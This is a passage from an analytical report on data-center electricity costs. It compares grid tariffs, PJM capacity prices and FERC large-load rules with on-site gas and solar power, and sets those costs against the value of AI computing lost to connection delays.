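Energy is the largest part of the cost of grid power. In most hours, the wholesale price is close to the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, which often burns gas. With gas at $4 per MMBtu, fuel costs $26 per MWh at a combined-cycle plant with a heat rate of 6,500 Btu per kWh and $42 per MWh at an old turbine with a heat rate of 10,500. More expensive gas therefore raises the grid price as well as the cost of on-site power. In Europe and Asia, where gas costs several times as much, a site would save most by connecting to a grid where nuclear or hydroelectric plants set the price for much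 of the year.

Transmission and delivery charges pay for the wires. A large data center usually connects at high voltage, so it avoids the cost of the local network that serves houses and shops. Its steady load also spreads a monthly charge per kW over more MWh. A charge of $6 per kW per month comes to about $10 per MWh at a load factor of 0.85, compared with about $16 at 0.5.

Connection works are the substation and lines that serve only the new site. Each $100 million spent on them adds about $1.50 per MWh if the owner recovers the cost over 20 years, or $3.50 over five.

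### Capacity prices in PJM

A capacity charge pays power plants to be available when needed, whether or not they run. PJM sets the price at auction in dollars per megawatt per day. A constant 1 MW load uses 24 MWh a day, so dividing the auction price by 24 gives the cost per MWh. If the load varies, the cost per MWh is that result divided by the load factor.

| Auction | Delivery year | $ per MW-day | $ per MWh, constant load | $ per MWh, load factor 0.85 |
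|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier price | 2024/25 | 28.92 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| December 17, 2025 | 2027/28 | 333.44 | 13.90 | 16.30 |
| July 14, 2026 | 2028/29 | 325.00 | 13.50 | 15.90 |

Both recent prices equal a cap that PJM agreed on with state governors and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. Even at the cap, the July auction left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to PJM (2026). The price would probably have been higher without the cap. PJM planned to hold the next auction, which covers 2029/30, in December 2026.

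A utility with its own plants, or a customer with a long-term contract, can avoid some or all of the auction price. Contracts also delay the effect on retail bills, and the $28.92 price still applied for the first five months of 2025. The 2025 industrial averages for PJM states therefore include only part of the increase.

The charge also depends on when a customer uses power. PJM utilities generally base each customer's share on its demand during the grid's few highest-demand hours of the previous summer. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy, quoted in the trade publication Utility Dive, estimates that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028. At the auction prices, both figures are consistent with a customer being charged for about 7 of its 10 MW. A data center that runs at full power through hot afternoons would be charged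 for nearly all of its load. One that halved its demand during the peak hours would save about $8 per MWh over the year.

Data centers are a large part of the reason for the high prices. PJM's independent market monitor attributes to them nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). But the shortage depends on forecasts, which have started to fall. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to close the gap, but it might need as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, according to Jefferies analysts (cited in Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

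Most grids have no auction like PJM's. Texas has no capacity market, so buyers pay to keep plants available through very high energy prices during shortages. In much of the Southeast, a single utility owns the plants and lines and includes the cost in its regulated rates. Some regions have spare capacity. The eastern part of the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), whose grid covers much of the Great Plains, had 5,752 MW more than it needed for summer 2026, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

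### Network upgrades

A new gigawatt of load can overload lines and transformers far from the site. FERC calls the work to fix this "network upgrades." A transmission owner that builds them adds their cost to the total it recovers each year from all users of its system. A data center therefore pays for part of its upgrades through its ordinary transmission charge, and other customers pay the rest.

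Other customers also risk bearing costs if the data center never opens or opens at half the planned size. FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), proposes a standard cost recovery agreement to protect them. According to the law firm White & Case, a large customer under such an agreement guarantees a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's revenue and puts up financial security.

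If the owner of the 1,000 MW site had to pay for $500 million of network upgrades by itself, it would pay about $7 per MWh over 20 years, a modest addition to a bill of $74 per MWh. The guarantee may matter more to a developer, because the payments continue even if the planned computing equipment is never installed.

FERC can decide how transmission owners recover these costs from wholesale customers, including the utilities that serve data centers, but states set the retail rates that divide a utility's bill between a data center and nearby households. This split leaves gaps in protection for local customers. Kansas regulators told FERC that minimum payments under their state's tariff protect local customers from the cost of a Kansas data center. Those customers could still have to pay a share of the cost of regional lines built for large loads that never appear. Howland (2026) reports in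 *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states argue the federal order itself fails to settle who pays for network upgrades.

In March 2026 the White House issued a proclamation on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which large technology companies promised to pay for their own power. FERC welcomed it as a commitment to shield retail customers from higher electricity prices. The pledge doesn't set a rate, so a company's power costs still depend on its utility's tariff and any contract it has signed.

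### Minimum-payment clauses

Many utilities now have a separate tariff for large loads, with terms that an ordinary factory would not face. A well-known example is AEP Ohio's tariff for new data centers above 25 MW, which the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved in July 2025. These data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. They must also prove they can afford it and pay an exit fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio only delivers power, so the minimum applies to its delivery charges, and customers buy their energy separately.

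Suppose a developer contracts for 1,000 MW at the delivery charge of $6 per kW per month, but builds only 500 MW of load. Once the ramp-up ends, it pays for 850 MW, or $61 million a year, which raises its delivery cost from $10 to about $16 per MWh. If it builds nothing, it still owes $61 million a year unless it pays to leave the contract.

The clause also discourages developers from asking for more than they need, or from filing the same request with several utilities.

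Under the commitment, a developer who starts with bridge power would pay for most of the grid connection even if the site kept running its generators after the connection arrived. The sensible comparison at that point is therefore between the marginal cost of on-site power and the price of grid energy.

### Standby charges

A data center with its own power plant can use a grid connection instead of spare generators, but it then pays a standby charge. Regulators are still deciding who should pay for the public grid that backs up these private plants (Farney, 2026, *Data Center Private Power*).

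The same delivery and capacity prices put a rough upper limit of about $26 per MWh on the cost of firm grid backup for an entire site, not counting any energy it draws from the grid. Reserving grid power for the site's whole peak load at the full $6 per kW per month adds $10 to the cost of every MWh the site uses. If the site also wants power during shortages, someone has to buy capacity for it, which adds another $16.

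Grid backup at the full rate costs more than the spare machines. In the engine example with an overbuild of 1.4, removing all the spares saved only about $15 per MWh over ten years. Grid backup would be cheaper if the site agreed to go without it during shortages, or reserved backup for only part of its load. Training sites can readily accept either condition because they can pause. Utilities may also charge less than the full rate, because customers' generators won't all fail on the same day.

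Until recently, a utility in PJM could avoid much of its transmission charge by subtracting the power its customers generated behind the meter from the load on which it paid, with no limit on the amount. The National Law Review reports that FERC has accepted a 50 MW threshold for this practice, and that the threshold does not count on-site backup power. A new 1,000 MW campus therefore won't be able to use on-site generation to remove its whole load from the transmission bill.

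FERC told PJM to create transmission services for customers who agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid. A campus with its own power plant could, for instance, pay for a small grid supply and generate the rest. That is likely to cost less than full standby service, but the savings will depend on each utility's rates and conditions.

### Why an average rate can be too low

The average US industrial customer used 77,256 kWh a month in 2024, a steady load of about 106 kW. The 1,000 MW site would use as much electricity as 8,000 such customers. A utility can add one more factory without building anything, but it has to build to supply a gigawatt. AES Ohio, for example, told FERC that it expected more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

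Existing rates also reflect plants and lines that utilities bought years ago and have partly paid off, but the cost of serving a new customer depends on current equipment prices. A new combined-cycle plant at $2,500 per kW produces power for about $69 per MWh over 20 years, assuming no spare units and $4 gas. PJM expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent in 2028/29, and building that much extra capacity for the new load would add about $5 per MWh. Delivery adds $10 and connection works add $3, for a total of $87 per MWh, or $94 with $500 million of network upgrades.

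So by this rough calculation, a site billed $74 per MWh might cost $87 to $94 per MWh to serve. Raising capital at 7 percent instead of 9 would save the utility about $6 per MWh on the plant, while taxes would raise the cost. The gap would be widest in states with low rates. In New Mexico, where industrial customers paid an average of $54 per MWh in 2024, the new plant alone would cost more than that.

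A data center may also pay less than the industrial average because its load is steady, it takes power at high voltage, and it can sometimes use capacity that would otherwise stand idle. These savings are real at 50 MW on a grid with spare capacity, but the case for them is weaker at 1,000 MW in a region already short of power plants.

To compare grid power with on-site power, a developer should use the grid tariff available to it, including the minimum payments, while an analyst asking which option costs society less should use the cost of new grid supply.

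### The federal orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. It made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear terms for large loads. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site, connected above 69 kilovolts and without its own generator on the same connection. A separate PJM case covers sites that share a connection with a generator.

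The operators had 60 days to defend their rules or propose new ones. In its summary of the orders, FERC asked for changes in these areas:

- faster application and study procedures
- published upgrade costs and protection against cost shifting
- terms for data centers with generation on site
- transmission services for customers who can reduce their load
- joint studies of new power plants and the large loads they will serve.

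Grid operators could ask for up to 90 more days, according to the consumer advocates' association NASUCA (2026). Five of them submitted large-load integration reforms to FERC in November (Patel, 2026).

Under its proposal, PJM would study generation and large loads together, cutting the expected study time from two years to one. Developers would have to put up money earlier in the process and show sooner that they are ready to build. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) adds that states would see which upgrades data centers had caused, so states could bill the data centers for those upgrades. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that other operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their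 own capacity, and clearer costs.

Approval is not certain. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power during shortages to large loads that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC held that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Since July 1, 2026, SPP has offered a voluntary conditional service to large loads that accept curtailment.

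The orders do not apply to Texas, whose grid is outside federal jurisdiction, according to ENR. Texas passed its own law, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. For new loads of 75 MW or more, it requires developers to show that they control the site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state.

### How long a connection takes

Published waiting times measure different things, and only some of them include construction.

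| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 years, by state (Newkirk and colleagues) | Time that new power plants spent getting connected in 2018–2023, used as a stand-in for data centers |
| More than 5 years in some regions (cited by Newkirk and colleagues) | Waits in the most congested queues |
| 2 years (PJM Inside Lines) | PJM's expected time to study new generation and service for large loads, without construction |
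| 1 year (PJM Inside Lines) | The same studies under PJM's November 2026 proposal |

The state estimates are the most useful for a national comparison, but a data center may connect sooner where a strong substation has spare capacity, or much later where the utility must build a new high-voltage line. PJM's two years are not directly comparable with the state estimates because the developer still needs the substation and any upgrades after the study ends.

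Halving the study time would therefore shorten the wait by a year, which is less than half of it. Interim grid service could save more time. PJM's proposal includes new services for large loads, and FERC wants these to cover the period while upgrades are being built. A data center that agreed to reduce its load when the lines were full could start on grid power before the upgrades were finished. With a small on-site plant or a battery, it could keep computing during those reductions.

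## Published comparisons of on-site and grid power, and why they disagree

Nearly all published US comparisons find that on-site gas power costs more than grid power. In the two that compare a particular type of plant with a single grid price, the difference is $15 to $22 per MWh. But estimates for a new combined-cycle plant range from $47 to $129 per MWh. They differ because some analysts price the plant alone while others price a dependable supply for a whole site, and because analysts spread the cost over very different numbers of years.

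### Rabobank's two estimates

*The sprint*, published by Rabobank in May 2026, puts on-site gas power at $100 to $165 per MWh and grid power at $90 to $95. The on-site estimate assumes engines at $1,500 to $2,000 per kW, an overbuild factor of 1.4 to 1.65, gas at $4.00 to $4.50 per MMBtu and cost recovery over ten years. Rabobank also drew on Lazard's 2025 range of $149 to $251 per MWh for peaking plants, which fits a data center poorly because those plants run so few hours.

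The levelized cost formula gives a lower range of $86 to $131 per MWh from Rabobank's other inputs, which include a 9 percent cost of capital, $12 per MWh for maintenance, and power use at 75 to 90 percent of the site's peak. Power from the most expensive plant would cost $165 per MWh only if the owner had to recover the plant's cost in about six years. Rabobank says its range depends partly on how long a site needs bridge power, so the top probably describes an expensive plant used briefly.

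Rabobank's *The marathon* (June 2026) models how the cost changes over time. For any given year, it divides the owner's total spending to date, including fuel, maintenance and rebuilds, by the electricity delivered to date. The model uses a gas price of $3.50 per MMBtu and inflation of 2.5 percent a year.

At year five, engines cost $107 per MWh, aeroderivative turbines $106 and combined-cycle plants $101, compared with $86 for grid power, the average US industrial rate in 2025. The cost of engines and aeroderivatives falls to around $80 by year nine, jumps to about $100 at the first major rebuild and then falls again until the next one. The cost of combined-cycle plants falls without such a jump. It reaches about $55 by year 15, slightly below the $58 for large simple-cycle turbines, and approaches $50 by year 30.

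These figures appear to leave out interest. Rabobank mentions none in describing its method, and a simple calculation without interest comes close to the published results. It assumes a combined-cycle plant that costs $2,500 per kW, has no spare units and serves a load with a load factor of 0.85. If running the plant costs $30 per MWh in the first year and that cost rises with inflation, the total cost averages $98 per MWh over five years and $58 over 15. Including a 9 percent cost of capital would add about $19 to either average, which would raise Rabobank's five-year figure from $101 to about $120 and its 15-year figure from $55 to about $74.

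Rabobank also makes a simplification that favors the grid: it raises the plant's running costs every year but compares them with today's grid price. If the $86 grid rate also rose by 2.5 percent a year, it would average about $103 over 15 years. A combined-cycle plant is therefore still cheaper in the long run after interest is included, provided that the site has some other backup and grid prices keep up with inflation.

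By year ten, each kW of engine capacity running at 85 percent has produced about 74 MWh, so the jump of $20 per MWh at that point implies a rebuild costing roughly $1,500 per kW. That is most of the price of a new engine, and Rabobank confirms that its rebuild includes new generating units. An overhaul that kept most of the old engine would cause a much smaller jump.

### From $47 at the generator to $114 for the site

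*Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compares nine on-site technologies with a grid price that rises as data centers add demand. Power from a combined-cycle plant costs $47 per MWh at the plant's terminals, but the complete-site cost is about $114. Grid power costs $92, so on-site power is about half the price of grid power at the terminals and 24 percent more expensive for the complete site.

The $47 and $114 estimates differ because Curcio uses the measured load of GPUs in training instead of assuming a steady, high output, and includes fuel delivery and standby charges.

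The next table shows how such costs can add up. It starts from Curcio's $47, but the other amounts are illustrative and use the grid prices from the PJM example. It assumes that $20 of the $47 is fixed cost for a plant running at 90 percent of capacity.

| Step | Assumption | Adds, $ per MWh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the terminals | Plant runs at 90 percent | | 47 |
| Delivered fuel | $1 per MMBtu for transport, heat rate of 6,500 | 6.50 | 53.50 |
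| Actual load | Load factor of 0.70 | 5.50 | 59 |
| Standby | Full delivery and capacity charges | 31 | 90 |
| Spare units | Overbuild of 1.5 | 13 | 103 |

Standby is the largest step, and utilities set it by regulation, so it can vary widely between sites with identical machines. Few owners would pay for both full standby and a full set of spares. A site with standby alone would pay about $90 in this example, close to Curcio's grid price. Reaching $114 would therefore take more expensive backup, more expensive fuel or a less even load than the table assumes. A developer with a cheap standby tariff could pay considerably less.

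Curcio's conclusion that "nothing beats the wire" also covers low-carbon options. A four-hour battery can supply at most about 18 percent of a site's annual energy. Hydrogen made with power at grid prices does not beat the grid on either cost or carbon. Every low-carbon option would cost more than grid power even if the conversion equipment were free.

### Estimates for the plant alone

Two widely used sources give the cost of a new gas plant without comparing it to a grid tariff. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) models a combined-cycle plant for a 627 MW data center in West Texas, opening in 2028. The plant costs $2,293 per kW and produces power for $61 per MWh over 20 years, in 2028 dollars. Power from a solar and battery system at the same site costs $130 per MWh, because the system needs 2,705 MW of panels and a 903 MW ten-hour battery.

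The plant in this comparison has no backup unit. S&P Global estimates that outages and maintenance would stop it for up to 9 percent of the year, leaving the data center up to 494 GWh short. A second identical unit would cover almost all of that. Its capital cost, spread over 20 years at a 9 percent annual rate, would add about $29 per MWh, bringing the total to $90. The solar system would also fall short during several cloudy days in a row or when snow stayed on the panels.

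Lazard estimates that power from new combined-cycle plants costs $51 to $129 per MWh and power from peaking plants costs $144 to $276, assuming a gas price of $3.45. Its example of a combined-cycle plant priced at recent equipment quotes comes to $107. The midpoint of the combined-cycle range rose from $78 in 2025 to $90 in 2026, according to Gas Outlook (2026).

Lazard's estimates also depend on the investor's cost of capital. Power from the average combined-cycle plant costs $74 per MWh at an after-tax cost of capital of 4.2 percent and $105 at 10 percent. A 25 percent change in the gas price moves either end of the combined-cycle range by only about $7. A large technology company that can borrow cheaply may therefore pay a much smaller premium for on-site power than an independent developer using the same turbines and fuel.

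Lazard says its analysis does not cover self-supply, so its figures do not include a data center's spare units or standby charges. EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* warns that comparing levelized costs directly is a misleading way to judge which technologies are competitive.

### A contract price and the case for the grid

The prices data centers actually pay would be the best check on these models, but few contracts are public. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) cites a reported price of $140 to $160 per MWh for a ten-year contract covering two 200 MW gas plants that the pipeline company Williams is building at Meta's campus in Ohio. That price is at least $33 per MWh higher than Rabobank's year-five cost for any of the gas plants it modeled.

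A contract price can exceed an engineering estimate because the supplier needs a profit after tax and takes the risk that the plant will be worth little when the contract ends. But one contract can't establish a market price, and Fowlie considers the size of the premium hard to determine. Fowlie's other main figure, $100 to $165, comes from Rabobank, so it isn't independent support for Rabobank's range.

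*The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026), written for RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, argues that grid power is cleaner and more affordable than on-site gas and can arrive fast enough. Rabobank and Curcio agree that grid power is cheaper. Speed is the harder part of the argument, and it matters because a developer may pay more for power rather than leave a building empty.

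### The results together

| Source | What the cost covers | On-site, $ per MWh | Grid, $ per MWh | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabobank, May 2026 | Gas plant with spare machines | 100–165 | 90–95 | 10 years; overbuild of 1.4–1.65; gas at $4.00–4.50 |
| Rabobank, June 2026 | Average cost up to year 5 | Engines 107; aeroderivatives 106; combined cycle 101 | 86 | Gas at $3.50; apparently no interest |
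| Rabobank, June 2026 | Average cost up to year 15 | Combined cycle 55 | 86 | Same |
| Curcio | Combined cycle at the terminals | 47 | 92 | No site costs |
| Curcio | Combined cycle, complete site | 114 | 92 | Standby, measured load and delivered fuel |
| S&P Global | Combined cycle without spares | 61 | None | 20 years; West Texas gas |
| Lazard | New combined cycle | 51–129; 107 at recent quotes | None | Gas at $3.45 |
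| Lazard | New peaking plant | 144–276 | None | Gas at $3.45; few running hours |
| Fowlie | Reported contract price in Ohio | 140–160 | None | 10 years; two 200 MW plants |

### Why the figures differ

**Where the analyst measures the cost.** Curcio's two figures for the same type of plant, $47 and $114 per MWh, differ by more than most figures from different sources do. S&P Global's $61 is comparable to Curcio's $47 because both measure the cost of power at the generator. Comparing either with a delivered grid price makes on-site power look cheaper than it is.

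**Years of use.** In Rabobank's model, the average cost of a combined-cycle plant falls by $46 per MWh between years five and 15, almost entirely because the owner spreads the capital cost over more electricity. The effect remains when interest is included. In the earlier calculations, recovering the cost of a combined-cycle plant over 20 years instead of ten and leaving out its spares lowered the total by $43 per MWh, which is most of the difference between S&P Global's estimate and Curcio's estimate for a complete site.

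**Gas prices** explain little of the disagreement among most of the US comparisons, which use $3.45 to $4.50 per MMBtu. Across that range, fuel for an engine varies by about $9 per MWh. The exception is the model by Newkirk and colleagues, whose eastern Colorado cases use $7.70, which adds about $36 per MWh to the cost of power from an engine compared with Lazard's gas price. In Europe or Asia, the gas price would matter more than any other difference in the table.

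Rabobank's overbuild range of 1.4 to 1.65 changes the cost by about $10 per MWh in the engine example. Estimates differ most between analysts who include spare units and those who omit them, especially for combined-cycle plants.

**Choice of machine.** Combined-cycle costs apply to only a minority of the plants planned for data centers. Simple-cycle turbines account for about 46 percent of planned off-grid data centers and engines for about 34 percent, according to the tracking firm Cleanview, cited in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026). Across behind-the-meter projects more broadly, Rabobank reports that combined-cycle plants make up 26 percent of the capacity whose equipment type is known. The engine and aeroderivative figures are therefore more useful for estimating what most developers will pay.

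The choice of grid price alone can change whether on-site or grid power looks cheaper. A national average of $86 per MWh suits a national comparison but may be far from the price at a particular site. Rabobank's year-five engine cost of $107 per MWh is $21 above that average and $33 above the $74 bill in the PJM example, but less than half the $215 that California's industrial customers paid on average in 2024. A large California site might pay well below the state average, however, and its gas could cost more than Rabobank assumes.

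A low average grid price can also mislead. Industrial customers in New Mexico paid an average of only $54 per MWh in 2024, yet Rabobank lists parts of the state, along with northern Nevada, Wyoming and parts of West Texas, among the places where permanent on-site power is most defensible. These areas have gas, land and permissive state rules, but too little grid capacity to supply a new gigawatt-scale customer at the existing rate.

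### Commercial interests

Most of these organizations have a business interest in the subject, though none mainly sells generators or grid power. Rabobank lends to energy projects, and Lazard (2026) advises on mergers and financing and manages investments. S&P Global sells energy data and forecasts. SemiAnalysis sells market models of the data center industry.

BloombergNEF sells energy research, and its latest data center report was commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds campaigns against fossil fuels. RMI has a policy goal but no product to sell. These interests don't suggest a common bias on cost. SemiAnalysis follows the boom in on-site power closely and still calls it expensive. S&P Global's figure for gas is favorable, but the omission of spare generators is a simpler explanation than bias.

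A larger problem is that the estimates share inputs. Rabobank used equipment prices from BloombergNEF, gas forecasts from S&P Global and Lazard's cost range for peaking plants, and Fowlie then cited Rabobank. Agreement among these sources may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates. Modo Energy's $125 per MWh for engines is also illustrative rather than an observed price.

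### Would bridge plants keep running after the grid arrives?

The comparisons so far concern unbuilt plants. The owner of an existing plant compares its marginal cost with the price of grid power.

BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that operators may have an economic reason to keep running plants meant to be temporary well after a grid connection becomes available. Lazard's analysis also suggests this, since existing conventional plants cost less to run than most new plants cost to build and run. BloombergNEF estimates that all the gas plants announced for US data centers would, if built and run, add emissions equal to 10 percent of the US power sector's 2025 total.

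With gas at $4 per MMBtu, an engine costs about $46 per MWh to run, an aeroderivative turbine about $44 and a combined-cycle plant about $30. All three costs are well below the average industrial power price of $86, so keeping the equipment running looks cheaper than buying from the grid.

That test is too simple, because an owner with a minimum-payment contract can avoid only part of the grid bill. The next table applies the running costs to the $74 bill from the PJM example.

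| What the owner can still avoid | Grid cost avoided, $ per MWh | Saving from running engines | Saving from running combined cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole bill, before signing for a connection | 74 | 28 | 44 |
| Energy and capacity, after signing | 61 | 15 | 31 |
| Energy alone | 45 | −1 | 15 |

The last row matters most for engines. The owner can avoid most of the capacity charge by running the engines only in the few peak hours that determine it. For the rest of the year, power from the engines costs $46, while the wholesale price averages $45 but changes every hour. The cheapest plan is to run the engines when the wholesale price is above $46 and buy from the grid otherwise. A combined-cycle plant would run much more often.

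The answer would be different in a region with a flat tariff instead of hourly prices. If the tariff's energy charge were above $46 per MWh, the owner could run the engines all year. But at $15 gas, an engine costs about $140 per MWh to run, so a European or Asian site that could buy nuclear or hydroelectric power for less would have little reason to keep using its engines.

#### Rebuilds and resale

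The running cost stays low only until an engine needs a major rebuild, which takes new capital. At the $1,500 per kW implied by Rabobank's model, the rebuild would add $31 per MWh over the next ten years, for a total of $77, more than the whole grid bill in the PJM example. If the rebuild cost only a third of a new engine's price, the total would be about $59, and the engines might still be worth running in a region with expensive grid power.

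An owner may stop using a plant even sooner if it can be resold. If the grid arrives in year five and an engine can be sold for half its original price of $1,850 per kW, keeping it for another five years, until it has no resale value, gives up $925 per kW. That is about $32 per MWh at 9 percent interest. Including this loss raises the cost of running the engine from $46 to $78 per MWh, so selling it makes more sense.

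Fowlie notes that xAI has already moved turbines from its first Memphis site to the next one. Large combined-cycle equipment is hard to move, so BloombergNEF's concern applies more strongly to it.

The calculation changes again if the site needs the engines for outages anyway. The owner will then keep them, and using them when grid power is expensive adds little more than the running cost. Rabobank expects engines at some sites to return to backup duty. It also describes a growing number of hybrid sites that have a limited grid supply and use their own plants to cover peaks and interruptions.

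Many developers rent their power, so whether they switch to the grid can depend more on their contract than on the cost of running the generators. A customer paying $140 per MWh would save $66 by switching to grid power at $74, even though the generators could run for $46. Bridge suppliers such as VoltaGrid and Enchanted Rock include termination terms in their contracts, which let the customer leave and the supplier move the generators elsewhere. A customer bound to fixed payments for ten years has much less reason to switch, because switching would save only the cost of fuel and maintenance.

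## What a year of delay costs compared with dearer electricity

A site that leaves 100,000 GPUs without power for a year forgoes about $2.1 billion of computing at 2025 rental prices. An extra $50 per MWh for electricity would add about $57 million a year to the cost of running them. A developer with chips waiting would therefore accept almost any premium in the published comparisons to start a year sooner. Starting sooner is worth much less to a developer who can put off buying the chips.

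### The arithmetic for 100,000 GPUs

Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of an Nvidia H100 at $2.40, the price on a Bloomberg rental index in May 2025. They treat this as a likely minimum because a company that couldn't earn that much from its own work could rent the chip out instead. In their model, 100,000 of these chips need a power system that can meet a peak demand of about 131 MW.

- One year of computing: 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = **$2.1 billion**
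- One year of a $50 premium: 131 MW × 8,760 hours × $50 = **$57 million**

The second figure is a little too high, because the site draws closer to 100 MW on average. Even so, the premium is only 6.6 cents per GPU-hour, less than 3 percent of the rent, so ten days of rent would cover the premium for a year.

The $2.1 billion is revenue, though, and the loss depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. If so, the owner loses nearly all of that revenue, because the chips are paid for and aging. A developer who can postpone the purchase also postpones the cost. If owning, housing and powering an H100 costs $2.00 an hour, a year's delay loses that developer a margin of 40 cents an hour, or $350 million in total.

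That is still six times the annual premium, so bridge power remains worth buying, because the owner pays extra only in years when the alternative is no power at all. The case for a permanent plant is less clear, because a premium of $57 million a year for 20 years has a present value of about $520 million at a 9 percent discount rate. A one-year head start wouldn't cover that, but a two-year head start would.

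### What a gigawatt of computing earns

The rental price can be checked against cloud contracts. IREN, a data center company, has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft for 200 MW of computing, or $9.7 million per MW a year. Nebius, a cloud provider, reports $20 million to $25 million per MW a year for four recent deals. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) compares an illustrative $125 per MWh for power from engines with $66 for grid power. That $59 premium would equal about 6 percent of revenue at IREN's rate and 2 to 3 percent at Nebius's.

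These shares are slightly higher than direct multiplication gives. For IREN, $59 over 8,760 hours comes to 5.3 percent of revenue. About 15 percent more power for cooling would account for the difference.

SemiAnalysis has published figures ranging from $10 billion to more than $100 billion per gigawatt a year. The next table shows the cost of a $50 electricity premium as a share of each figure, before allowing for cooling.

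| Source of revenue | $ million per MW a year | Share taken by a $50 premium | Days of revenue that pay for a year's premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN's contract with Microsoft | 9.7 | 4.5% | 16 |
| Cloud rental (Pandey and colleagues) | 10–12 | 3.7–4.4% | 13–16 |
| H100 rental at $2.40, per MW of peak load | 16 | 2.7% | 10 |
| Nebius's recent deals | 20–25 | 1.8–2.2% | 6–8 |
| Large clusters available within months | up to 50 | 0.9% | 3 |
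| Selling the output of a leading model | 100 | 0.4% | 2 |

The figures differ mainly because they measure the income of different companies. Pandey and colleagues' figure of $10 billion to $12 billion is what a cloud company earns by renting out chips. On that basis, opening a 200 MW site six months early brings in an extra $1 billion to $1.2 billion.

*SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates revenue of about $12 billion a year per gigawatt, based on a rent of $3 per GPU-hour. Those figures imply about 2.2 kW of power per chip, compared with 1.3 kW of peak load for each H100 in the 131 MW example. Newer chips do more work but use more power, so a gigawatt can run fewer of them.

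An AI company could take in the $100 billion by running its own model on those chips and charging customers for the answers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated this figure by simulating a leading model on recent Nvidia hardware at the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charge software developers. The company would pay the $12 billion in rent out of that revenue, and much of the rest has to pay for the research and training that produced the model.

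Holbrook and colleagues calculate that, with this revenue, a $5 billion power plant for a gigawatt of computing would pay for itself in 20 days. At ordinary rental rates, that would take five months.

The higher figure is a poor estimate of the average value of a gigawatt because it assumes that paying customers keep the chips busy, whereas a training run earns nothing until the company releases the model. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at just over $25 billion in early 2026. At $100 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic would have needed only about a quarter of a gigawatt to earn that much, and it almost certainly used more. An AI company that could rent capacity elsewhere during a delay would also keep its sales and lose only the cost of renting.

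A year of delay can be expensive. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, SpaceX, which now includes xAI, can deliver large clusters in three to five months and charges $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. At the top of that range, customers pay $38 billion more than the ordinary rent, or over $4,000 for every MWh the chips use. Part of that premium may reflect Elon Musk's bargaining position, and it may not last, because customers can cancel at 90 days' notice. But it is the closest thing to a market price for getting computing sooner, and it far exceeds any estimate of the extra cost of on-site power.

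### Adding delay to the cost of power

The arithmetic so far compares one year of delay with one premium. A developer has to choose among power sources that differ in both cost and speed. Newkirk and colleagues put the two on one scale by modeling four ways to power the same site:

- **Grid connection:** the site pays its state's average industrial price once the connection is ready.
- **Off-grid gas turbines:** the model picks the cheapest suitable plant from 16 turbine models and adds enough diesel generators to carry the whole site.
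- **Solar panels and batteries on alternating current (AC):** inverters convert the output of the panels and batteries to AC, the form of electricity the grid uses.
- **Solar panels and batteries on direct current (DC):** the site skips that conversion, because panels, batteries and chips all work on DC.

DC systems leave out the inverters, which saves equipment and reduces energy losses. On average, they cost 18 percent less than AC systems, a difference of about $90 per MWh. For a 100,000-GPU site in West Texas, a DC system costs $270 per MWh and an AC system costs $330.

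Every system serves the same load. The servers train AI models around the clock, with random variation of 8 percent from hour to hour, and the power needed for cooling depends on the local weather. To get the peak load, the model multiplies the servers' maximum power by the cooling overhead in a very hot hour and adds a 5 percent margin. It repeats the calculation at 4,317 evenly spaced points across the mainland United States.

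The assumed build times are two years for solar and batteries, four years for gas turbines and 2.5 to 5 years for the grid, depending on the state. The gas figure includes three years for delivery of the turbine and about one more year for construction that can't start until it arrives.

The speed-adjusted cost adds lost computing to the ordinary levelized cost:

Speed-adjusted cost = present value of (capital + running costs + lost computing) / present value of electricity delivered

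Lost computing in a given year = idle hours × number of GPUs × $2.40

The calculations for all four systems use a 7 percent discount rate and end in year 27, so a system that starts later has fewer years to deliver electricity. The next table gives the results for 100,000 GPUs in southeastern Colorado, with gas at $7.70 per MMBtu. Costs are in 2022 dollars per MWh.

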